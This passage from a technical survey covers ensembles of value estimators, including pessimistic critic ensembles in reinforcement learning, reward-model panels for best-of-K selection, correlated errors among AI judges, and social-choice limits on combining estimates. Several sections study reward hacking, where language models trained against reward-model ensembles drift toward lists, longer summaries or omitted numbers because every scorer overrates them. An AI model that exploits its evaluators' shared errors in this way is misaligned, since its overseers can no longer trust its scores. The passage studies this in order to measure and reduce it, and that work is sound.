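The last two columns give the share of randomly initialised ensembles that would choose A. If the critics' errors average zero, A is the better action, and each added critic makes the mean more likely to choose it and the minimum less likely to. The minimum is the safer rule only if A's high average is suspect, for instance because the data contain few actions like A. But more critics provide no new data about A, so they are no reason to distrust it more. Under the minimum rule, the number of critics determines both how well disagreement is measured and how large the penalty is.

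Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe REDQ, or randomised ensembled double Q-learning, in *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method*. REDQ keeps a pool of critics, takes the lower value of a random pair, and makes 20 training updates for every step in the environment. Because it always compares two critics, the expected penalty in the simple model stays at 0.56σ however large the pool is.

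SAC-N uses the whole pool. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, introduced it for offline learning and needed 200 to 500 critics on the hopper tasks. By the formula, that many critics put the minimum about three standard deviations below the mean. Their second algorithm, EDAC, gave slightly better results with fewer than 50. It adds a term to the critics' training loss that penalises them for being too alike:

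λ × the sum, over all pairs of critics, of cos(∇ₐQᵢ, ∇ₐQⱼ)

The gradient ∇ₐQᵢ points in the direction in which a small change in the action raises critic i's estimate fastest. If all the gradients point the same way, the policy can raise every estimate, including the lowest, by moving the action in that direction. Making the gradients differ prevents this and increases σ for unfamiliar actions, so fewer critics are needed to produce a sufficient penalty.

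### Lower bounds and quantiles

Subtracting a multiple κ of the standard deviation from the mean makes the penalty independent of the number of critics. In the example above, B wins whenever κ is greater than 2/3, whether the agent has four critics or 400. This method also allows larger penalties than taking the minimum can practically produce. Ghasemipour and colleagues used κ = 4 or 8 for their most difficult tasks. Under the simple model, an agent would need more than 10,000 critics for the minimum to average four standard deviations below the mean.

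The best κ varies a lot between tasks. *GEM* applies the penalty only when it compares candidate actions, so its designers could try different values of κ without retraining. They chose κ = 1 for simulated walking robots and for mazes with a rolling ball, and κ = 3.5 for mazes with a four-legged robot.

Another way to soften the minimum is to use a low quantile of the critics' estimates. The third-lowest of ten normally distributed estimates averages 0.66σ below the mean, only slightly more pessimistic than the lower of two. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, apply a related rule to an ensemble of learned environment models instead of critics. They average the k lowest values that the models give an action, with the most weight on the lowest. They prove that the result becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows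 and less pessimistic as k increases, so a designer who enlarges the ensemble can raise k to compensate.

It's less clear that quantiles improve results. Wu and colleagues train several policies alongside several critics. For each policy, they take a chosen quantile of the critics' estimates, then use the median of these values across policies as the target. On five simulated robots, this did significantly better than TD3 on three after 100,000 steps and was never significantly worse. But it never did significantly better than REDQ, and after 300,000 steps it was significantly worse than REDQ on two of the five. Their algorithm also chooses its exploring policies in an unusual way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantile.

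### Shared and separate training targets

The mathematics of Ghasemipour and colleagues explains how a pessimistic target shared by all the critics can end up raising values.

They study extremely wide neural networks, whose training has an exact description. Each critic begins with different random weights, so it brings its own error d₁, d₂ and so on to each recorded step. Bootstrapping and generalisation then carry these errors into the value of some other action with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. A weight can be negative, because training that raises a network's output for one action may lower it for another. The penalty after training is

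- with separate targets, the standard deviation of w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …
- with a shared target, w₁ × (standard deviation of d₁) + w₂ × (standard deviation of d₂) + …

Shared targets can make the penalty for uncertainty too lenient or too harsh. For example, two independent errors might have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and weights of 1 and −0.6. With separate targets, the penalty is √(1² + 1.2²) = 1.56, which is how much the critics actually disagree about the action. With a shared target, it is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, a small bonus for an uncertain action. If the second weight is +0.6 instead, separate targets still give 1.56, but a shared target gives 2.2, which is more than the actual disagreement.

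If the agent stores its values in a table instead of using a network, the weights depend only on how often one state leads to another, and they can't be negative. Chen and colleagues extend their penalty to such tables by subtracting it at every step of the calculation. They prove that, with a suitable penalty, the method uses data about as efficiently as any method can. Subtracting a penalty at every step is therefore sound in principle, but it can fail when the agent uses a neural network.

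The experiments support this account. On the easier walking tasks, four critics with a shared target of the mean minus the standard deviation did worse than a single critic. In six mazes with a four-legged robot, shared targets failed completely, while separate targets averaged 74 with four critics and 84 with 64, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. The best earlier method, IQL, averaged 63. It avoids the problem of unfamiliar actions by learning only from actions in the dataset. The larger ensemble helped most in the larger mazes, where it raised one score from 47 to 73. However, Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each maze, and training 64 networks was about a sixth as fast as training four. They also tried ensembles that need less computation because the critics share most of their layers, but these failed in the mazes under most settings.

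### When the minimum helps and when it hurts

Two experiments support the plain minimum for agents that gather their own experience. *ADDQ* (2025) mixes the single-critic and double-critic targets in proportions that depend on the state and action. In actor-critic tests on simulated robots, this mixture did better than either target alone, but much worse than the minimum of two critics. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) reports that a version of the two-critic minimum is crucial for stable training. Its critics predict a distribution of possible returns, and they can overestimate whole regions of that distribution as well as its average.

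*Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that agents with small policy networks underestimated values, so the researchers replaced the minimum in SAC with the mean or even the maximum of the two critics. Over ten runs per setting, this raised the value estimates and often improved performance considerably. On one hopping task, a small policy network trained this way sometimes outperformed a full-sized one trained with the minimum. One possible reason is that a small policy network is less able to exploit the critics' errors, so there is less overestimation for the minimum to correct.

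Results from offline learning are even more mixed. The averages below come from standard benchmark scores listed in *GEM*, on the same scale as before. ReBRAC is a carefully tuned method with only two critics and additional safeguards.

| Tasks | IQL | ReBRAC | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking and running tasks | 81.6 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 92.9 |
| Three mazes with a rolling ball | 46.2 | 96.8 | 141.3 | 82.6 |
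| Six mazes with a four-legged robot | 57.2 | 78.4 | 0 | 0 |

SAC-N has the best score of the four in one kind of maze but scores zero in another. EDAC is best at walking and running but also scores zero in the difficult mazes. Pessimism alone can't explain these zeros, because Ghasemipour and colleagues did well in the same kind of maze with very large penalties and separate targets. SAC-N and EDAC instead train all their critics toward a shared target, based on the minimum of the critics' estimates. The table compares complete algorithms, so it doesn't prove that sharing is the cause, but it matches what Ghasemipour and colleagues found when they changed only the targets. ReBRAC's results suggest that a modest penalty combined with other safeguards is more dependable than a very large ensemble.

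The gap between SAC-N and EDAC also varies widely between datasets, which average scores don't show. On one hopper dataset, recorded from a mediocre policy, SAC-N scored 41 and EDAC 102. On the corresponding dataset for a running robot, SAC-N scored 68.2 and EDAC 67.7.

### Pessimism and exploration

Low value estimates cause a further problem for an agent that gathers its own experience, because it may never try the actions it has underrated. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a small maze with two routes to the goal. The short route usually has a low cost but carries a small risk of a very high one. The long route has a fixed cost within the permitted limit, so a cautious agent should take it, but the one they tested took neither route and never reached the goal. They attribute this to a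 lack of exploration, because the agent had overestimated the long route's cost and did not try it often enough to correct the estimate.

They solve this by using different rules for exploring and for learning the final policy. While exploring, the agent estimates reward as the mean of its critics' estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation, and it is similarly optimistic about cost. The final policy remains cautious. With this change, the agent found the long route.

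Optimism also has theoretical support. In *Quantile of Means*, Cassel and Rosenberg (2026) divide an agent's experience of each action evenly among several estimators and use a fixed quantile of their estimates. The estimators predict losses, so a low quantile is the optimistic choice. They prove that in problems small enough to store in a table, this method explores about as efficiently as any algorithm can, without a formula for the uncertainty. The number of estimators needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. A designer who wanted pessimism could use a high quantile instead.

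However, removing the pessimism from training isn't a safe way to encourage exploration. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that overestimating the values of unfamiliar actions does little harm to exploration in itself, but can make a value network's parameters explode and reduce its ability to keep learning. That favours McCarthy and colleagues' approach of adding optimism only when choosing exploratory actions.

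### Adjusting the penalty to the data

A fixed penalty is the same whether a situation is well or poorly documented. In Chen and colleagues' rule, an option's penalty halves when it has four times as many readings. Agents with continuous states can't count readings this way because they rarely see exactly the same state twice. Adaptive methods therefore use disagreement among the estimators instead of counts.

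Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, adds such a method to IQL. An ensemble of networks estimates the value of each state s, and their standard deviation σ(s) measures disagreement. Since a disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and trivial in another, the method needs a scale. It sets aside a fifth of the data and checks by how much the value of each recorded state differs from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A high quantile of these differences, q, then serves as the unit:

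u(s) = σ(s) / q

The method values a state close to the average of the actions recorded there when u(s) is well above 1, and closer to the best of them when u(s) is well below 1. It also subtracts κσ(s) in the critics' training targets. The procedure for finding q comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique with guaranteed error rates. The guarantee applies to the differences in the held-out data and, as Upadhyay acknowledges, doesn't ensure that the value of any particular state is right.

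On the nine walking and running tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three runs, compared with published scores of 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. It improved on IQL in every task, by 0.1 to 8.1 points, and used about a tenth of the memory that Upadhyay estimates for EDAC.

Upadhyay also tested what happens if κ is the same for every task:

| κ | Walker | Hopper | Hopper, varied data | Average of four tasks |
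|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 77.4 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 45.3 |

The fourth task, a running robot, scored about 45 at every κ. Upadhyay concludes that no single penalty suits every task, pointing out that κ = 1 scores 77.4 on the walker but only 13.7 on the hopper with varied data. But κ = 0 was best on both of those tasks, and only the other hopper dataset clearly favoured a penalty. Even with κ at zero, the method still adjusts each state's value for the critics' disagreement there, so it isn't fully optimistic. The table is therefore better evidence that adding a second penalty to the first can be harmful.

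Choosing κ separately for each task raised the average to 59.4, 1.7 points higher than with κ = 0. Each figure comes from a single run, and the gain is well within the noise. Another run with κ = 0 scored 74.7 on the walker instead of 82.5. The scores for the hopper with varied data are also hard to interpret. The full method scored 59.3 in this test, but its average in the main results is 101.6 over three runs that supposedly include the same random seed. The other two runs would have had to average about 123, higher than any score in the main results, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

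UNIQ is only partly adaptive, because someone still has to choose κ for each task. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* goes further and learns during training how strongly disagreement should count. But all these methods depend on the estimators disagreeing where the data are thin, which they don't always do. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that when a dataset contained only expert behaviour, even large ensembles of separate critics could need an extra training term that lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to the recorded ones. The critics had no examples of bad actions to learn from, so their disagreement was a poor guide to which actions were bad.

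## Errors that all the estimators share

Critics that learned from the same data can agree on a value and all be wrong. Best-of-K selection is a simple setting for studying this problem. A language model writes K answers to a question, several reward models score them, and the user receives the answer with the highest combined score. Each reward model learns to score answers from examples of which ones people or other models prefer. The task ends with the answer, so there is no bootstrapping and no later action to misjudge. A bad choice among the K answers can come only from the scores or from the rule that combines them.

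Best-of-K is also a strong method. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) found that on two tasks it came close to the highest reward achievable for a given departure from the original model, while three common training algorithms fell well short.

### Ensembles of reward models in 2023

Best-of-K selection favours answers that the reward model overrates, just as agents that maximise estimated value favour overrated actions. Two studies from 2023 tested whether using several reward models would prevent this, and one reached a much more optimistic conclusion than the other.

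In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, and trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. They then used the large model to score the answers that the small models preferred. With up to 12,500 answers per question, the ensembles improved the final score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single reward model. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pairs, the gain rose to about 75 per cent. With these faulty labels, however, choosing by the mean eventually produced worse answers as the number of answers per question grew, while choosing by the minimum, or by the mean minus a penalty for variance, did not.

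In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on human preferences for each task and network size. They pretrained the same network from five different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two models pretrained from different seeds disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

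On a summarising task, ensembles of reward models selected better summaries when their members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ordinary ones from the same language model. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The aggregation rule generally made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall.

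Eisenstein and colleagues also trained language models to maximise the ensembles' scores, and the models developed behaviours that every member of the ensemble rewarded. An assistant began to write about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summarisation models doubled the length of their summaries, while models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that reward models score borderline cases differently but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data, where further training takes the language model.

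### The part of the error that averaging leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of these results. They call the scorers judges, a term that also covers language models prompted to grade answers. For an answer of true quality q, judge j gives the score

score = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

The offset bⱼ is the same for every answer to a given question, so it does not affect which answer has the highest mean. The error eⱼ varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the answers that the language model might write. Suppose there are J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, and whose offsets are equal. Then

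- variance of the mean's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]
- expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. The two quantities add up to σ². One part of the judges' error shifts the panel's mean, and the rest appears as disagreement.

If four estimators each have error variance σ² and their errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the error of their mean has variance 0.625σ² and their expected disagreement is 0.375σ². Four estimators with independent errors would reduce the variance to 0.25σ², so the correlated four are equivalent to only 1/0.625 = 1.6 independent ones. Adding more estimators helps little because the variance cannot fall below ρσ². At this correlation, even an unlimited number is equivalent to only two independent estimators.

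Disagreement can therefore be a misleading guide to a panel's reliability. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part that all judges share and a part of its own, with a total variance of 1:

| Panel of four | Variance of shared part | Variance of individual part | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Diverse judges | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

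The diverse judges disagree nine times as much, but their mean has about a third of the error variance.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell how large the shared part is. Consider two answers and four judges:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | True quality, case 1 | True quality, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
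| Plain prose | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

In case 1 the panel's mean is exactly right. In case 2 every judge gives the list two points too many and the prose two points too few, so the panel picks the worse answer. The scores are identical in both cases, so a developer can't tell the cases apart by any calculation from the scores.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. Suppose a quantity h varies between answers and averages zero. If h is added to the true quality of each answer and subtracted from every judge's error, the scores and the disagreement between judges stay the same, but the error of the mean changes by h. Collecting scores on more questions does not help, because the same substitution works for every question. To find the shared error, the developer needs outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

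Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result about training. As an ensemble of reward models with unbiased errors grows, training on its mean approaches training on the true reward. If the reward models share a bias, it approaches training on the biased reward instead. Their formula for the optimally trained model shows how much damage this can do:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / λ)

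Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If all the reward models overrate an answer by one point, the odds of choosing it over a correctly scored answer are too high by a factor of exp(1/λ), which is 7.4 when λ is 0.5 and 55 when λ is 0.25.

### How far a search can exploit the error

In best-of-K selection, the winner's score can overstate its quality by at most the largest error among the K answers. Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Leaving aside the constant offset, they then show that

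expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

where v, for normally distributed errors, is the variance of the mean's error. With K = 32, the limit is 2.63σ for one judge and 2.08σ for the four correlated judges, a reduction of 21 per cent. A longer search cancels this gain. Four such judges choosing among 256 answers have the same limit as one judge choosing among 32.

The user's expected loss in quality is at most twice the bound above. The winner's panel score is at least as high as that of the truly best answer, so the winner's quality can be lower by at most the difference between their errors.

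These limits are loose. In the simulations that Afrin and Shihab used to check their formulas, quality and errors are normally distributed and vary equally. The expected values for 32 answers can then be calculated directly, here in units of σ:

| Panel | Worth in independent judges | Upper limit on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
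| Four judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 2 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Four independent judges | 4 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Four independent judges do much better than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.5.

The theory also covers a search that uses earlier scores to decide which answers to try next, as long as the errors stay equally well behaved given everything seen so far. It does not cover training in which the language model keeps adapting to the panel and the errors don't meet that condition. The list-writing assistant came from this kind of training.

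### How correlated real judges are

Afrin and Shihab measured the correlation among reward models from three model families. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent reward models. Moving from one reward model to these four reduced the overstatement at K = 32 by 33 per cent for one language model and 46 per cent for another, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10 and 16 per cent. They tested just one panel of four, so the result may depend on which reward models were in it. They also had to use another reward model to measure true quality.

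*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A larger panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

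The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On three other tasks the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a developer needs correct labels to know which member is best.

Models from different companies still made correlated errors. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and a panel with only the best model from each family was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Some of the items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the human majority is not always clearly wrong. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

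Correlations between pairs of estimators also don't determine how often all the estimators fail together. Suppose three estimators are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of any two are independent. If all three are mutually independent, they all fail on one question in eight. Two other cases also keep every pair independent. If either exactly one estimator fails or all three do, with the four possible patterns equally likely, all three fail on a quarter of the questions. If either exactly two fail or none do, again with four equally likely patterns, all three never fail together.

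*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures it in 67 models that answer questions themselves. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method that selects one of their answers could be right on those problems. Statistical models based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.1 to 2.3% of the problems.

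The format of a test can hide joint failures. On 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, no question was missed by every model. When Chen removed the options, every model missed the same ten. With so many models, a few lucky guesses are enough to prevent a joint failure on multiple choice. However, five language models graded the open answers, so some of the ten may be shared grading errors.

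Chen's results also show that diversity helps when the models are similar in quality. On a hard multiple-choice test, three different models of similar quality scored 2.7 points higher on average than three samples from the single best model. When three models of unequal quality voted on the same test, they scored 10 points lower on average than the best of the three.

### Six rules on the same answers

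Afrin and Shihab tested whether a better aggregation rule helps when judges share part of their error. They compared six rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. One of the rules, covariance weighting, weights the judges to minimize the estimated variance of their combined error. Another, CARE, is a statistical method that is meant to separate quality from other influences that the judges share.

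| Rule | Correct answers chosen in 120 problems |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. The language model was right only about 3 per cent of the time, so picking at random would have produced about four correct answers. Only 44 of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 answers, which made the rules hard to tell apart. The rules may therefore not be equally good, but any advantage over the mean was too small for this test to detect.

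The panel helped compared with using one judge. On average, a single judge chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points less often than the five-judge mean did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The difference was clearer for overstatement, where the best single judge overstated the winning answers significantly more than the mean did, and only covariance weighting did no worse than the mean.

Most such rules cannot remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the mean, the minimum, the median and any weighted average whose weights add up to one all rise by two points, and the penalty for disagreement does not change. These rules differ only in how they treat the judges' individual errors. This fits the earlier experiments, where the cautious rules helped most when Coste and colleagues had corrupted the labels, and the choice of rule mattered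 little with the human preference data that Eisenstein and colleagues used. Kohli likewise found that weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score on the 1,000 items only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

### Measuring the shared error from outside

Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality an anchor, such as a checked answer, a human rating or a judge that is not on the panel. A single noisy anchor is not enough to measure the error that the judges share, because the anchor's own error enters the comparison with every judge and looks exactly like a shared error. In a simulation where the error of the judges' mean score had a variance of 0.625, using an anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626 for that variance.

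With two anchors, the noise can cancel:

1. Take two answers to the same question, and subtract the first anchor's rating of each from the panel's score.
2. Take the difference between the two results, which removes any constant offset for that question.
3. Do the same with the second anchor.
4. Multiply the two differences, halve the product and average it over many questions.

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's errors, they average out and leave the variance of the panel's error. In the simulation, this method gave 0.623 at the same noise level. Afrin and Shihab then add a margin for chance to get a certificate, a limit on overstatement and lost quality that holds with a chosen probability. The certificate requires scores within a fixed range but, unlike their earlier bound, does not assume normal-like errors.

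On the mathematics problems, one anchor was whether the answer was correct and the other was a separate reward model. The certificate was valid but uninformative, because every resulting limit was as wide as the score range. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical variance estimate was 0.017 and the margin for chance was about 0.61, some 36 times larger. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, so shrinking it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The margin is so large partly because the method allows for the widest variation that the score range permits.

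The method is also hardest to apply where developers need it most. Correct answers make an excellent anchor in mathematics, but a developer who can check every answer has little need for a panel to choose among them. For open-ended questions, both anchors might have to be learned judges, and there is little reason to assume that their errors are unrelated. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges from different families and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended questions. At least one judge was therefore a poor guide to quality there, and a developer could not tell which from the scores alone.

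### Acting on disagreement

The part of the error that shows up as disagreement between estimators is still worth acting on. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for the same answer varied widely. In a small simulation with three options, a policy that ignored how noisy each estimate was ended up worse than its starting point in 39% of runs, compared with 0.15% for a policy that moved more cautiously towards options with noisier estimates. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that this caution never increases the chance of ending up worse than the starting point. The proof assumes that errors are independent and average zero, which rules out a shared bias.

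In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several language models on separate parts of a preference dataset and favour answers to which every model gives a reasonably high probability. This lets them use agreement between models without training separate reward models. Splitting the data makes the models less likely to share chance errors, but a bias that runs through the whole dataset will be present in every part.

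Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply caution only when selecting among finished answers, so nothing needs retraining. Each answer receives several scores R, which their method combines as

V = −(1/β) ln[average of exp(−βR)]

V is close to the mean score when β is close to zero and approaches the minimum as β grows. Suppose one answer scores 10, 10, 10 and 2, with a mean of 8, and another scores 7.5 every time. The first answer's value is 7.68 at β = 0.05, so it is chosen, but its value falls to 7.33 at β = 0.1, so the second is chosen instead. One version of the method also rejects answers whose mean exceeds V by more than a set amount. Another finds all the answers whose V is within a small margin ε of the highest and picks the one with the least disagreement.

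The version with the margin did best when people rated the answers. Its average rating was 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the highest mean, and the average for the worst tenth of questions rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The gain depended strongly on how much people disagreed about the answer with the highest mean:

| Questions, by human disagreement | Average gain in rating | Wins, ties and losses |
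|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.13 | 11, 80, 9 |
| Second | 0.24 | 17, 71, 12 |
| Third | 0.45 | 34, 55, 11 |
| Fourth | 0.76 | 42, 50, 8 |
| Highest fifth | 1.04 | 51, 45, 4 |

In tests based on human ratings, Zou and colleagues used different raters to inform the selection and to evaluate it, so the gains are real improvements in how people rated the answers. But they are better evidence about handling differences between people than about correcting errors that reward models share.

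Without human ratings, the method can rewrite each answer several times and measure how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after adjusting for answer length and average score. A version with three reward models beat choosing the answer with the highest mean score on 296 of 500 questions and lost on 36. This comparison is weaker evidence because the same three reward models selected and evaluated the answers.

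Rewriting an answer can expose some shared errors, but only if the rewrite changes the feature that wrongly raises the reward models' scores. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that rewrites which preserve an answer's style may miss a bias towards that style, so they also tested rewrites that standardise length, formatting and flattering or apologetic phrases. If a list scores lower when rewritten as prose with the same content, part of its original score came from the format. This test works even if every reward model has the bias, because the assumption that format should not matter comes from the developer and not from the scores.

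### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between judges can be useful evidence that they are right. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, while the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the items on which the judges disagreed. Someone who accepted only unanimous verdicts would have avoided about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have set aside two-thirds of the items.

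If the estimators' scores are on a common scale, low disagreement shows that the errors they don't share are small. Adding another estimator of the same kind is then unlikely to change the result, so a developer can save that expense.

In the other 29 errors, all nine judges gave the same wrong label, which is a reason not to rely on agreement. If judges of this accuracy were independent, Kohli would expect an error rate of about 0.02% on unanimous items, or less than one error in 319. Keeping only unanimous verdicts makes the remaining errors rarer but harder to notice.

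The 9.1% also does not carry over to best-of-K selection. A search picks the highest-scoring answers and therefore favours those that the whole panel overrates, whereas Kohli's items were not selected for high scores. A penalty for disagreement strengthens this effect by also favouring answers on which the judges agree. The winner will then tend to have low disagreement whether it is good or not, so the judges' agreement on it is much weaker evidence of quality than the same agreement on a randomly chosen answer.

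High disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is bad either. When judges make different mistakes, their scores are far apart, but the mean may still be accurate. Disagreement can also come from an ambiguous question or a real difference in what people want. Afrin and Shihab used disagreement to choose which questions to train a language model on. In three training runs, this beat random selection by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 points on a separate judge's scale, which is too little evidence to tell whether the method helps.

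## Value estimates that have no common scale

Estimators that learn from the same reward share its units, so averaging their values makes sense even when some are wrong. Estimators for separate goals have no shared unit. A delivery robot's estimates for speed and for keeping clear of pedestrians might both be perfectly accurate, yet they don't determine how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

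### Multiplying one goal's rewards by ten

Multiplying every reward for a goal by ten also multiplies its Q-values by ten. The ranking of actions stays the same, so an agent with only that goal would behave as before. An agent that adds up the values of several goals may choose a different action, because this goal now has ten times as much weight.

The values for the robot's three actions add up to 15 for A, 12 for B and 14 for C, so the robot takes A. Multiplying the pedestrian values by ten changes the sums to 15, 48 and 59, and the robot takes C instead. Rescaling can also change the choice under the minimum rule. Multiplying the speed values by ten raises C's minimum from 3 to 5, while A's stays at 0 and B's at 4, so the choice moves from B to C. A vote still picks C in both cases.

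This matters most when different people write the parts of an agent. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) describes a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. If a programmer swaps in a wolf module with rewards several times larger, the rabbit almost stops looking for food. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) measures how much such a change lowers the score. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) notes that designers who add values must therefore craft every module's rewards carefully.

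Human ratings can have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that some graders are tougher than others, so an A from one person is not necessarily a stronger sign of quality than a B from another.

### Five conditions that no rule can meet together

An ideal rule would choose sensibly without depending on the estimators' arbitrary scales. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that no rule can do this in general. They treated the estimators as voters and applied economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about elections. After Arrow, Amartya Sen and Kevin Roberts studied the case in which voters supply numbers instead of rankings.

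The result concerns rules that put the actions in a consistent order, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. With three or more actions, no such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- Universality: the rule works for any set of estimators, whatever values they assign.
- Unanimity: if every estimator values A above B, the rule ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on the estimators' values for A and B, and not on any other action.
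- Scale invariance: rescaling one estimator's values does not change the result.
- Non-dictatorship: no single estimator gets its way in every case.

Simpkins and Isbell describe scale invariance only in terms of multiplication, which makes the condition too weak for the theorem. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a value's sign, so a rule could rank actions by how few of their estimates are negative, use one fixed estimator to break ties, and still meet all five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this rule as an example of what becomes possible when zero means the same thing for everyone. To rule it out, the condition must also require that the result stay the same when a constant is added to all of one estimator's values.

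This demand is fair in a task that never ends, because an extra reward of 1 at every step raises all the Q-values by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, and leaves the best policy unchanged. In a task that can end, the same bonus might make the agent prolong the task. Zero is then not arbitrary, so designers have less reason to insist on the full condition.

### Why numbers add nothing to rankings

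Q-values are subject to a theorem about rankings even though they also show how strongly an estimator favours an action. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why. Suppose an estimator values A at 10 and B at 0. Multiplying both values by 0.01 and adding 5 gives 5.1 and 5.0. A scale-invariant rule must treat the two pairs alike, so it can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one. The estimator's gap between A and B could be compared with its gap between A and C, but independence forbids using C to rank A and B.

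The rule can use only the order in which each estimator ranks each pair of actions. A majority vote on each pair can produce a cycle. If three estimators rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Arrow's theorem shows that any other way of combining the pairwise rankings that avoids cycles must violate another of the theorem's conditions.

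The familiar rules give up different ones:

| Rule | Condition it gives up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean | Scale invariance | A larger scale gives an estimator more weight |
| Minimum | Scale invariance | Rescaling changes which estimate is the lowest |
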